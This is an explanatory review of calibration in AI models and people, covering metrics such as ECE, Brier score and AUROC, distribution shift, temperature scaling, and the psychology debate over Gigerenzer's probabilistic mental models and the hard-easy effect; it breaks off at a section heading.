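# Human calibration research and the overconfidence of AI models under distribution shift

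## What calibration, overconfidence and distribution shift mean

Calibration is how closely the confidence of a person or model matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Psychologists apply this standard to people answering quiz questions, and machine-learning researchers apply it to models that label photographs or answer questions in text. Both groups have found a good deal of overconfidence, meaning confidence that exceeds accuracy.

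In models, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy often grows when the data change. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that they had rewarded during training for well-calibrated confidence. They used two sets of mathematics problems, one much harder than the other. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about why a similar mismatch occurs in people. Their explanations predict when a judge will be overconfident, when the error will reverse, and how large it will be, though these predictions may or may not hold for models.

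In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) separate three meanings of "overconfidence": overestimating one's own performance, placing oneself too high relative to others, and being too sure that a belief is precise. About 74% of the overestimation studies they surveyed measure confidence item by item. For example, a participant reads "absinthe is (a) a liqueur or (b) a precious stone", picks an answer, and gives a probability between 50% and 100% that it is right. A probability that is too high is both overestimation and excess precision, so this format cannot separate the two. Tests of AI models mostly use the same format, so the comparison between people and machines relies on this item-by-item sense of overconfidence.

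### Measuring the gap

Confidence is the probability a person or model gives that its chosen answer is correct, and accuracy is the proportion of answers that are correct. The simplest measure of miscalibration is the difference between them:

overconfidence score = mean confidence − proportion correct

A negative score means underconfidence. Because the score averages over all answers, overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. A calibration curve avoids this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the judge is perfectly calibrated and below it if the judge is overconfident.

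Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. In the version that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, with N answers in total and n(b) of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where the sum runs over the bins, acc(b) is the accuracy in a bin and conf(b) its mean confidence. Suppose a judge answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence:

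| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points |
| 80% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 40 points |
| 70% | 30 | 3 | 10% | 60 points |

Mean confidence is 81% and 47 answers are correct, so the overconfidence score is 0.34. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60, which is also 0.34. The two scores are equal only because mean confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin.

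This is a badly calibrated judge, and yet the confidence ratings carry a lot of information. The usual measure of that is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, define it in plain words as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one:

AUROC = P(c of a correct answer > c of a wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

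Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 47 correct and 53 wrong answers in the table make 2,491 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,764 of them and ties in 553. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of about 0.82. Someone who knew this judge's habits could read "90%" as 80%, "80%" as 40% and "70%" as 10%, which would make the numbers perfectly calibrated without changing the AUROC.

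A judge can also be well calibrated but unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a judge who gives every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy (47% in this case) has an ECE of zero.

The Brier score is sensitive to both failings. It is the mean squared distance between confidence c and outcome r, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

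Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − r)²

Lower is better. The judge in the table scores 0.323, the one who always answers "47%" scores 0.249, and the re-read version of the table scores 0.163. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give a useful way to take the score apart: uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. For the table this is 0.249 − 0.086 + 0.160. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, resolution measures how far the bins differ from one another in accuracy, and reliability is the squared calibration gap. (For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually compute the Brier score over the whole list of class probabilities, so its values are not comparable with these.)

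Unlike ECE, the Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the choice of bins can change the ECE and that small test sets make it unreliable. ECE is still the most popular measure, but it is hard to interpret when reported without accuracy.

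### Where a model's confidence comes from

An image classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits z(1), …, z(K) into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over all K classes. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model's answer is "cat" and its confidence is 84%. The softmax always shares out 100% among the classes on the list, whatever the picture shows. A photograph of a lorry gets its shares of cat, dog and fox too, and high confidence requires only that one logit exceed the others by enough.

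Language models also end in a softmax, but it gives probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment), not the probability that an answer is true. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, a 2025 paper, sorts methods for estimating how likely an answer is to be true into three families: token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by combining the probabilities it assigned to each token of its answer. Kim and Kang take the geometric mean, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √0.36 = 0.6. According to *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), the raw values are often saturated and unreliable, because models are trained to predict the next token, not to estimate whether a finished answer is correct. The values also depend on the text before the answer.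 Kim and Kang kept the answers of five models on four question sets fixed and changed only the preceding text. Mean token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Measured after the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set; measured after the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20.

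A simpler method is to ask the model for its best guess and the probability that it is correct, which requires only the text of the reply. However, the stated probabilities tend to cluster at high values. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5, and that high values were common on wrong answers too. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a hybrid method in which they gave a proposed answer back to the model, asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and took the token probability of "(A)" as the confidence.

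Confidence can be measured by asking a model the same question repeatedly and counting how often its answers agree. If it gives the same answer in seven of ten attempts, its confidence in that answer is 70%. This method works on commercial models whose token probabilities are not available, but a model that makes the same mistake in all ten attempts will be assigned 100% confidence in a wrong answer.

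Researchers who find that a language model is overconfident therefore need to report how they asked for its confidence. The choice of measure is less open to dispute for image classifiers, since nearly everyone uses the largest softmax probability as the model's confidence.

### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers were using several names for the same concept and sometimes one name for different concepts, and proposed definitions that later work has largely kept. In the examples below, x is the input and y is its correct label. Each hypothetical model has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on data like its training data.

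Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a classifier might label every picture as a cat or a dog with 90% confidence, and be right on 95% of daylight pictures and 55% of night pictures. If seven-eighths of the original pictures were taken in daylight, its overall accuracy on them is 90%, which matches its confidence. If half of the new pictures were taken at night, its accuracy falls to 75% while its confidence stays at 90%.

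In prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequency of the classes p(y) changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) uses the example of lung X-rays in a pandemic. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of healthy patients and 70% of patients with pneumonia, with a mean confidence of 90% in each group. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% when the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 20% to 60%. Mean confidence stays at 90%, because pure label shift does not change the distribution of the classifier's outputs within each class. Hospitals face this problem in practice, and *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) lists recalibration among the steps needed when disease frequency changes.

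Concept shift changes p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Suppose a company decides that newsletters now count as spam, and that 15 of every 100 messages are newsletters, all of which the filter used to pass correctly. Its accuracy drops from 90% to 75%. Its confidence cannot change, because it depends only on the messages, which are the same as before.

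Real shifts can mix these types. Moreno-Torres and colleagues excluded cases in which everything changes at once because these are rarer and, in their view at the time, impossible to solve.

Under these definitions, distribution shift can also cause underconfidence. If the new cat and dog pictures had all been taken in daylight, accuracy would have risen to 95% and the same classifier would have been underconfident. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove a general condition for covariate shift. Calibration carries over to the new data exactly when, at every level of confidence, the average true probability of the label across inputs given that confidence is the same as on the old data. The cat and dog pictures violate this condition because those given 90% confidence now include more night scenes.

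In Dong and colleagues' example, the inputs are numbers centred on −0.5 in the old data and +0.5 in the new. The model gives one of the two classes a probability of 75% at both x = −1 and x = +1, where the true probability is 50%. The shift changes which of the two points is more common but leaves the 25-point error unchanged. So the size of a shift in the inputs does not by itself determine the size of the miscalibration, or even its sign. Working those out requires knowing which inputs share a confidence level and how accurate the model is on each.

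### Temperature scaling

Models can be miscalibrated even without distribution shift. Guo and colleagues made this widely known in 2017, when they compared a small five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. On test images like those they were trained on, the deeper network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for the older one. ECE was between 4% and 10% for most of their data sets and models.

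Their explanation, which they stopped short of calling causal, is based on the training objective. Networks learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower this average further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error on test pictures continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, while the negative log-likelihood on those pictures rose.

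Temperature scaling corrects much of this by dividing every logit of the trained network by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 from the cat example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "cat" drops from 84% to 63%. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. T is set to the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples that the network did not train on. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the deep network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

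In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox, who used the same parameter to detect probabilities that "vary too much". Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the poor calibration of language models fine-tuned on human feedback.

Temperature scaling works for data like the data used to choose T, as Guo and colleagues assume. The cat and dog classifier had no calibration error on familiar pictures, so its fitted temperature would be 1, which would leave the 15-point gap on the new pictures unchanged. Ovadia and colleagues fitted temperatures on clean images and then distorted the test images. ECE was low for slight distortion and rose markedly as the distortion grew.

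### Explanations from psychology

Temperature scaling corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy without explaining it, and researchers disagree about what causes the gap in people. Some attribute part of it to noisy measurement, since random error in confidence ratings and test scores can make unbiased judges look overconfident. Others hold that confidence responds too little to difficulty, which would produce the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence on hard sets of questions shrinks or turns into underconfidence on easy ones. The item-selection account, part of the theory of probabilistic mental models, attributes the gap to the choice of test questions. It holds that people learn how far to trust a cue from their everyday environment, and that the test questions are unrepresentative of that environment.

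## The German cities experiments and the theory of probabilistic mental models

*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) set out the theory behind the item-selection account. Psychologists had mostly explained overconfidence by a flaw in reasoning, such as people's tendency to look in memory for evidence that supports the answer they have already chosen. Gigerenzer and his co-authors started from the more charitable assumption that people are good judges of how reliable their knowledge is.

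### From a question to a confidence

The theory covers immediate answers, not the results of long reflection. Its standard example is the question "Which city has more inhabitants, Heidelberg or Bonn?"

A person first tries to answer from memory. Someone who remembers that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and that Bonn has more than 290,000 can answer "Bonn" with 100% confidence. People can also answer by elimination. Someone choosing between Poland and Portugal for a car marked P can pick Portugal if they know that Polish cars carry the letters PL. Gigerenzer and colleagues call this a local mental model because it involves only the two objects in the question. Memory sometimes fails, so they expect a few of these answers to be wrong. They cite an estimate that people answer only about 19% of general-knowledge questions in this way.

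If direct retrieval fails, the person constructs a probabilistic mental model (PMM). This places the two cities in a reference class, such as all German cities, and looks for cues, which are facts that tend to go with a large population. One cue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German soccer league, which then had 18 teams. The authors checked this cue for the 1988/89 season against all West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. In 91% of the pairs in which only one city had a team, that city was the larger one. This figure, 0.91, is the cue's ecological validity. The cue validity is what the judge believes the same figure to be:

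cue validity = p(a is larger | a has a team and b does not; R)

where a and b are the two cities and R is the reference class. A different reference class has different cues, and the soccer-team cue is no help with Hyderabad and Islamabad.

The person tries the cues in order of validity and stops at the first one that separates the two cities. A cue does this only if the person knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. The person may think "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each city, which makes nine combinations, and the cue is usable in only two of them. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so the soccer-team cue fails. Several other cues also fail, such as being the capital of a federal state or having a short code on car licence plates (large cities usually have one letter, smaller ones two or three). Eventually the person may remember that Bonn was the capital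 of West Germany. The person then answers "Bonn", with confidence equal to that cue's validity. The validity is not especially high, since Bonn, as the authors put it, "is not exactly London or Paris".

If no cue separates the cities, the person guesses and reports 50% confidence. Otherwise a single cue determines both the choice and the confidence, and further cues have no effect, even if they favor the other city. The stated justification for this strong simplification is the time pressure of a long quiz, along with an earlier experiment in which people asked for every reason for and against each answer gave only about three.

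### Why the choice of questions matters

Confidence formed in this way will match accuracy if the judge's cue validities equal the ecological validities and the test questions are a representative sample, drawn at random from the reference class.

Gigerenzer and colleagues assume that when people have had repeated experience of a reference class, their cue validities are about right on average across the group. They call this "a bold assumption" and support it with studies in which people registered the frequency of events accurately and with little effort. They also state that if the environment changes, or an experimenter changes it, a judge who was well adapted to the old one may go wrong "in a predictable way", a limit that bears directly on distribution shift.

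Ordinary quizzes break the condition about sampling. The authors' example is "Which city is farther north, New York or Rome?" Almost everyone gets it wrong, which makes it a good quiz question, while nobody would bother to ask about Berlin and Rome. Suppose a student answers every question with a cue that is right 90% of the time in the reference class. On random pairs the student is 90% confident and 90% correct. If a quiz writer fills half the quiz with exceptions to the cue, the student is still 90% confident but only 50% correct. For answers based on cues, the theory's rules imply that

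overconfidence score = Σ s(i) × (v(i) − a(i))

where s(i) is the share of questions that cue i decides, v(i) is the validity the judge attributes to it, and a(i) is how often it points to the right answer among the questions in the test. A selected sample changes a(i) and leaves v(i) alone. If the quiz writer favours exceptions, the result is overconfidence; if the quiz writer favours easy cases, it is underconfidence.

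The theory treats an estimate of one's total score as a different kind of judgment. Someone asked "How many of the last 50 questions did you get right?" thinks of earlier quizzes, not of German cities. The authors compare this to a wine taster whose friend likes to test him with untypical bottles. He may be fairly sure of the region each time he tastes a wine, but he also knows that his friend's choices will catch him out in the long run. If the friend secretly switched to picking bottles at random, the taster's confidence in each answer would be about right and his estimate of his overall success would be too low. The same reasoning for quizzes gives these predictions:

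| Questions | Confidence in single answers | Estimated number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quiz | Too high | Accurate |
| Random sample from a familiar reference class | Accurate | Too low |

The difference between the two columns is called the confidence-frequency effect. The theory also predicts that people who look back at all the answers they gave with, say, 90% confidence will not overestimate the percentage that were correct either, because these estimates too draw on experience of quizzes.

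PMM theory also predicts that the hard-easy effect depends on how the experimenter obtained the questions and not on difficulty alone. People should show no overconfidence on two random samples from familiar reference classes, even if one is much harder than the other, and should be equally overconfident on two sets that depart equally from random sampling. The effect should reverse when the harder set is a random sample and the easier one is a selection of tricky questions.

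### Eighty students and 300 pairs of cities

Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of no earlier study of confidence that had drawn its questions at random from a defined reference class. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 possible pairs as questions. For comparison, they took 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zip fastener dates from before or after 1920. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions, choosing between two answers and marking their confidence from 50% to 100% for each. The table also includes a second experiment, with 97 other students and 210 city pairs.

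| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Cities, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Quiz, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Cities, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

Participants showed the usual amount of overconfidence on the quiz, but almost none overall on the cities. Their score on the cities was close to zero (−0.9) because underconfidence at the lower end of the confidence scale cancelled out overconfidence at the upper end. When they were 100% confident, they were right 90.8% of the time on the cities and 72.4% of the time on the quiz.

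After each block of 50 questions, the students estimated how many they had answered correctly. On the quiz, their estimates were too low by an average of only 1.2 questions, even though their confidence in single answers was nearly 14 points too high. On the city questions, their estimates were too low by about nine questions per block, and 71 of the 80 students underestimated their success. One student guessed 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23 for the six blocks of city questions but scored 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32.

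At the end, the students estimated what percentage of their answers at each confidence level were correct, across both kinds of question. For answers given with 100% confidence, they estimated 93.0% and the true figure was 88.8%. For answers given with 50% confidence, they estimated 49.8% and the true figure was 56.3%. Their estimates were too low at five of the seven levels, as predicted, though by less than expected.

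Half of the students had read a warning that most people overestimate their knowledge, and half had been promised 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance in their group. The warning made no difference to confidence. The prize offer raised confidence by 3.6 points on average without improving the answers. The researchers admit that their theory cannot explain this increase.

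The second experiment was designed partly to rule out an effect of the response scale. Students who suspect trick questions might want to report a confidence below 50%, and a scale that starts at 50% would raise their reported confidence. So 47 of the 97 students used a scale from 0% to 100%. They went below 50% on only 1.1% of their answers, and their overconfidence on the quiz was 14.4 points, compared with 16.4 for students using the shorter scale. On the city questions, overconfidence was 3.7 points with the full scale and 1.8 with the shorter one. The standard error of the 3.7 figure is 1.23, so the students using the full scale were slightly overconfident even on a random sample of cities. It is fair to say that overconfidence "largely disappeared", but the paper's later claim that it was eliminated in both experiments is too strong.

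Another possible artefact is that people might use percentages and counts differently, so that they express the same feeling as a high confidence and a low number correct. To test this, separate groups estimated their success after every 50, 10, 5 or 2 questions. If the formats alone were responsible, the length of the series should not matter. But the difference between mean confidence and estimated success shrank from 18.9 points after 50 questions to 6.9 after two on the quiz, and from 15.7 to 3.3 on the cities. After only two questions, people can remember how sure they were and base their estimate on that.

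In interviews, students who had estimated a success rate below 100% for their "100%" answers said they had been certain of each one. They also knew that a few of them must be wrong, but not which ones.

### Selection or difficulty?

The main weakness of the experiments is that the random questions were also much easier than the quiz questions, as the table shows. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the hard-easy effect alone might therefore account for the difference in overconfidence.

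Gigerenzer and colleagues did compare questions of equal difficulty, but they did so to test whether subject matter affected overconfidence, since the quiz covered many topics and the random set covered only cities. They picked 50 of the 300 city pairs, matching each to a quiz question with the same success rate. The students were about as overconfident on those 50 pairs as on the quiz, so subject matter does not explain why overconfidence disappeared in the random set.

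The comparison cannot separate selection from difficulty, however, because the researchers selected the pairs by their difficulty. Suppose students are always 72% confident on ten pairs of cities, and get 90% right on seven of the pairs and 30% on the other three. Their average accuracy is then also 72%. If only the three hard pairs and two of the easy ones are kept, accuracy drops to 54% while confidence stays at 72%, and the students are overconfident by 18 points. This would happen whether they had inferred their confidence from well-learned cues or had no sense of difficulty and said 72% to everything. Selecting questions that people got wrong necessarily lowers accuracy, and the result is predicted by any theory in which confidence follows difficulty imperfectly.

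A proper test needs two random samples of unequal difficulty. In *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, Hoffrage (2011), one of the original authors, concedes the problem and reports his attempts to solve it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. He first gave 56 students in Konstanz 100 random pairs of German cities and 100 random pairs of American cities. He expected the American ones to be much harder, but the students got 75.7% right on the German cities and 76.0% on the American ones. In *The recognition heuristic*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) recall that the result "ruined the experiment" and baffled the group for days. A colleague then pointed out that ignorance can be useful, because if a German student has heard of only one of two American cities, it is probably the larger one.

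In the failed experiment, the students were 79.5% confident about German cities and 72.3% confident about American ones, which made them overconfident by 3.8 points on the German set and underconfident by 3.7 on the American set. Of the 56 students, 48 had a higher overconfidence score for the German cities. The two sets were alike in difficulty and selection, so neither can explain the difference. The students seem to have trusted their answers more where they knew more, and to have underestimated how often recognition alone would lead them to the correct answer.

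In his next attempt, Hoffrage asked 100 students in Salzburg which of two famous people was born earlier and which of two lived longer, drawing the pairs for both questions from the same list of 286 names. For Plato and Einstein, the birth question is easy and the lifespan question is hard. Accuracy was 73.5% on the birth questions and 57.1% on the lifespan questions, and confidence fell almost as much, from 76.8% to 62.3%. Overconfidence was 3.3 points on the easier questions and 5.2 on the harder ones. PMM theory predicts no difference in overconfidence. The 1.9-point difference was just statistically significant, but it is very small for a change in accuracy of more than 16 points. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that difficulty by itself does not create overconfidence.

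Gigerenzer and colleagues had already found some support for their predictions in the published literature. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people were more overconfident about general-knowledge questions than about the results of upcoming basketball games, although the games were harder to get right. The theory predicts this reversal because nobody can select future games for their surprising results. In a 1988 experiment by Keren, people who identified letters after a short or a long glimpse were right 63.5% and 77.2% of the time, respectively, and showed no significant overconfidence in either condition. Another of Keren's tasks, detecting large gaps in rings, produced considerable underconfidence, which the theory cannot explain. Gigerenzer and colleagues knew all these results when they decided which tasks counted as selected, so this evidence is weaker than if they had predicted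 the results in advance. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) later addressed the dispute over difficulty using a much larger collection of studies.

### Which reference class?

Critics also questioned whether random sampling removes overconfidence. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, cited experiments with slightly harder questions in which people were overconfident on randomly drawn pairs. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, argued the same. Kahneman and Tversky added that people are overconfident when they predict recessions, medical diagnoses and bridge tournaments, where nobody has picked the questions to mislead. They also asked what would count as a representative set of questions for a subject such as politics or baseball.

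Hoffrage himself found one of the clearest examples of overconfidence on random pairs. He drew some pairs from the 75 largest American cities and others from the 32 largest, with ten students in each condition. On plain random pairs, the overconfidence score was −1.6 points for the 75 cities and 12.1 points for the 32. The scores were 9.4 and 9.9 points in two further conditions with the 32 cities, in which he controlled how often the students' knowledge could separate the two cities in a pair.

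Both sets were random samples from a defined reference class, but leaving out the smaller cities removes many of the easy comparisons, so cues point to the right answer less often. For German cities, Hoffrage calculated that raising the minimum population from 100,000 to 300,000 changed most cue validities by about 10 points on average. The students were 10.8 points less accurate on the pairs from the smaller set but 2.9 points more confident, perhaps because more of the names were familiar.

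Hoffrage had predicted overconfidence for the smaller set. He explained that the students had learned their cue validities from a wider range of cities than the one in the test, which keeps the theory's main idea intact. But it also means that the experimenter's reference class may differ from the judge's. Random sampling guarantees good calibration only if the two are the same, and the 1991 experiments may have succeeded partly because 100,000 inhabitants happened to be a suitable cutoff.

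### Can people learn cue validities?

The theory requires people to know roughly how often each cue is right. Working this out exactly for the soccer-team cue alone would mean checking all 2,080 pairs of the 65 cities. In *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models*, Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas (2008) argued that the data make many of the theory's assumptions questionable. They extended the criticism to the "fast and frugal heuristics", simple decision rules that Gigerenzer and others had since developed from the theory.

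One of their objections was that the mind would need an automatic frequency counter to put cues in order. In *Fast and frugal heuristics are plausible models of cognition*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein (2008) replied that only a few of the heuristics put cues in order, and that people can get the order from evolution, from others or from their own experience, without such a counter. The critics also held that nobody can compute cue validities because memory does not record missing information. Gigerenzer and his colleagues replied that, if this were so, no measure of co-occurrence could be computed and most theories of how people learn cues would be invalid. The critics also complained that nobody had built the use of recognition into a model of memory, but two psychologists had done so in 2005, in ACT-R, a computer model of cognition.

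The reply is more convincing about how people choose answers than about how confident they are. To decide which cue to try first, a person only needs to know how the cues rank, and can easily learn from friends that soccer teams are a better sign of a city's size than licence plates. To be well calibrated, the person also needs to know that the soccer cue is right about 91% of the time. PMM theory therefore depends more on learning from frequencies than the later heuristics do.

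Kahneman and Tversky cite a 1988 experiment by Gluck and Bower that counts against such learning. Participants diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from patterns of four symptoms and learned after each diagnosis whether they had been right. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when participants later estimated how often the rare disease accompanied each symptom, they answered as if the two were equally common. These estimates are effectively cue validities, and they were wrong even after 250 cases with feedback. German students learn about their country's cities by growing up there, which differs from a few hundred laboratory trials, so the result does not refute the assumption for them, but it shows that experience with feedback is not always enough.

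Kahneman and Tversky also objected to the 1991 paper's treatment of the confidence-frequency effect. The paper presents the effect as new, but they credit it to Ruth May, who found in 1987 that students who answered 72% of questions correctly were 81% confident on average but put their overall success at 63%. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people can judge a case from the inside, by its particular details, or from the outside, as one of many similar cases, and that they tend to take the inside view of single questions. This explains the difference between the two judgments without any learned cue validities, so the effect by itself does not favour PMM theory.

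The other complaint was about whether overconfidence is an error at all. Gigerenzer (1991) had argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that overconfidence violates no law of probability. Many statisticians apply probability only to long-run frequencies, and they would see comparing confidence in a single answer with a frequency as "comparing apples with oranges". Kahneman and Tversky answered that most experimenters had told their participants to match the two. They added that a patient whose surgeon is "99% confident" of success would have good reason to be upset on learning that such predictions come true only 75% of the time. They have the better case on this point, because the students in the second German experiment had received the same instruction, and the 15-point gap on the quiz was a failure to follow it, whatever the cause.

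### What the theory rules out

PMM theory allows for overconfidence, underconfidence and good calibration, sometimes in the same person on the same day. It is still testable because it rules out other results.

The theory rules out overconfidence on a random sample from a reference class that people know well, so hard and easy random samples should not differ in overconfidence. The overconfidence scores of 2.8 points in the second cities experiment and 3.3 and 5.2 points for the famous people are minor violations, and Hoffrage attributes part of the 5.2 points to random error and scale-end effects. The 12.1 points for the 32 American cities are a serious violation unless the students had a wider reference class in mind.

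The theory also implies that asking people for a reason against their answer should not lower their confidence on average, because the next cue that comes to mind is as likely to support the answer as to contradict it. When Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tried this in 1980, overconfidence fell by only 1 or 2 points.

Under the theory, people who suspect that a quiz is full of tricks should lower their estimate of how many answers they got right, but not their confidence in any single answer. People rarely gave confidence ratings below 50% in the second experiment, which fits this prediction, but there are exceptions. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked audiences outside the United States whether Detroit or Milwaukee is larger, some people chose Milwaukee although they had never heard of it, because they expected a trick question.

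The theory rules out none of these outcomes if researchers choose the reference class after seeing the results. Gigerenzer and colleagues list which reference class a person will use as an open problem, and one of their examples shows the danger. In a 1980 experiment by Robyn Dawes, people judged which of two tones was longer. They were almost perfectly calibrated when the second tone was longer and very overconfident when the first was. Gigerenzer and colleagues explained that Dawes had unwittingly selected for a known illusion, in which the more recent tone seems longer. That may well be right, but almost any case of overconfidence could be explained this way afterwards.

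In a strict test, researchers would fix the reference class, the cues and their validities in advance, and the theory would then predict how overconfident or underconfident people would be. Suppose that Bundesliga clubs moved to smaller cities until the soccer-team cue was right in only 60% of pairs. People who had not noticed would still be 91% confident, so they would be overconfident by 31 points on the questions this cue decides, even if the experimenter drew the pairs at random. If the cue became right in 97% of pairs, they would be underconfident by 6 points. Researchers cannot make such changes to real cities, but they can train a neural network on pictures in which a cue works and test it on pictures in which the cue no longer does.

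## A review of 130 data sets on the hard-easy effect

In 1977 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. People were overconfident on sets of general-knowledge questions when they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident when they got more right. Scott Plous wrote in his textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (1993) that people who were right about half the time, no better than chance, were 65% to 70% confident. Later reviewers treated this hard-easy effect as one of the most reliable findings about confidence.

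In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky used the hard-easy effect to object to the German cities experiments of Gigerenzer and colleagues. If random sampling removed overconfidence only by producing easier questions, people should still be overconfident on a random sample of hard questions.

### Strength and weight

Griffin and Tversky proposed that confidence departs from accuracy because people base their confidence mostly on the strength of the evidence rather than its weight. Strength is how clearly the evidence favours one answer, and weight is how much of it there is or how far one can trust it. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength and low weight. If the proposal is right, people would be overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when plentiful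 evidence points only mildly one way.

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, included a draft of the paper with a simple test of this idea. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw twelve sets of results, each with more heads than tails, and gave the probability that the coin favoured heads. If either side is equally likely to be the favoured one at the start, the right answer depends only on the lead of heads over tails:

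odds that the coin favours heads = (0.6 / 0.4)^(heads − tails)

A lead of five gives odds of about 7.6 to 1, or 88%, however many spins it took. The students' confidence fell steeply as the number of spins grew:

| Spins | Heads | Share of heads | Correct probability | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 7 | 78% | 88% | 77% |
| 17 | 11 | 65% | 88% | 64.5% |
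| 33 | 19 | 58% | 88% | 60% |

The students came close to reporting the share of heads. Their median answer was within four points of that share for every set of results except the two that were all heads. Strength counted nearly six times as much as weight in their judgments, although the two should count equally.

Tversky (1992), in the final *Decision Under Conflict* report, extended the idea to knowledge questions. People base their confidence on the balance of arguments for and against an answer and give too little weight to how good those arguments are. He held that this can explain the effect of difficulty. Someone comparing two American states might feel as sure about which has the better-educated population as about which is larger, even if impressions are a much poorer guide to education than to size.

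Another experiment in the 1990 draft supports this reading. Students interviewed a stranger for five minutes, then predicted their own moves and the stranger's in a game in which each player could cooperate or compete. They were 84% confident in the predictions about themselves and were right 81% of the time. They were almost as confident about the stranger, at 83%, but were right only 68% of the time. Nobody had picked the stranger's moves for being surprising, so item selection does not obviously explain the overconfidence. A defender of PMM theory could reply that five minutes is too short to learn which cues predict a stranger's behaviour.

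Kvam and Pleskac (2014), in *The strength and weight of evidence in choice and confidence*, again found that people overemphasise strength relative to weight. The bias seems real where an experimenter can vary the two separately. In a quiz, however, nobody can measure how much evidence a participant has, so a researcher might infer that the evidence had little weight just because the participant was wrong.

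### How noise imitates the effect

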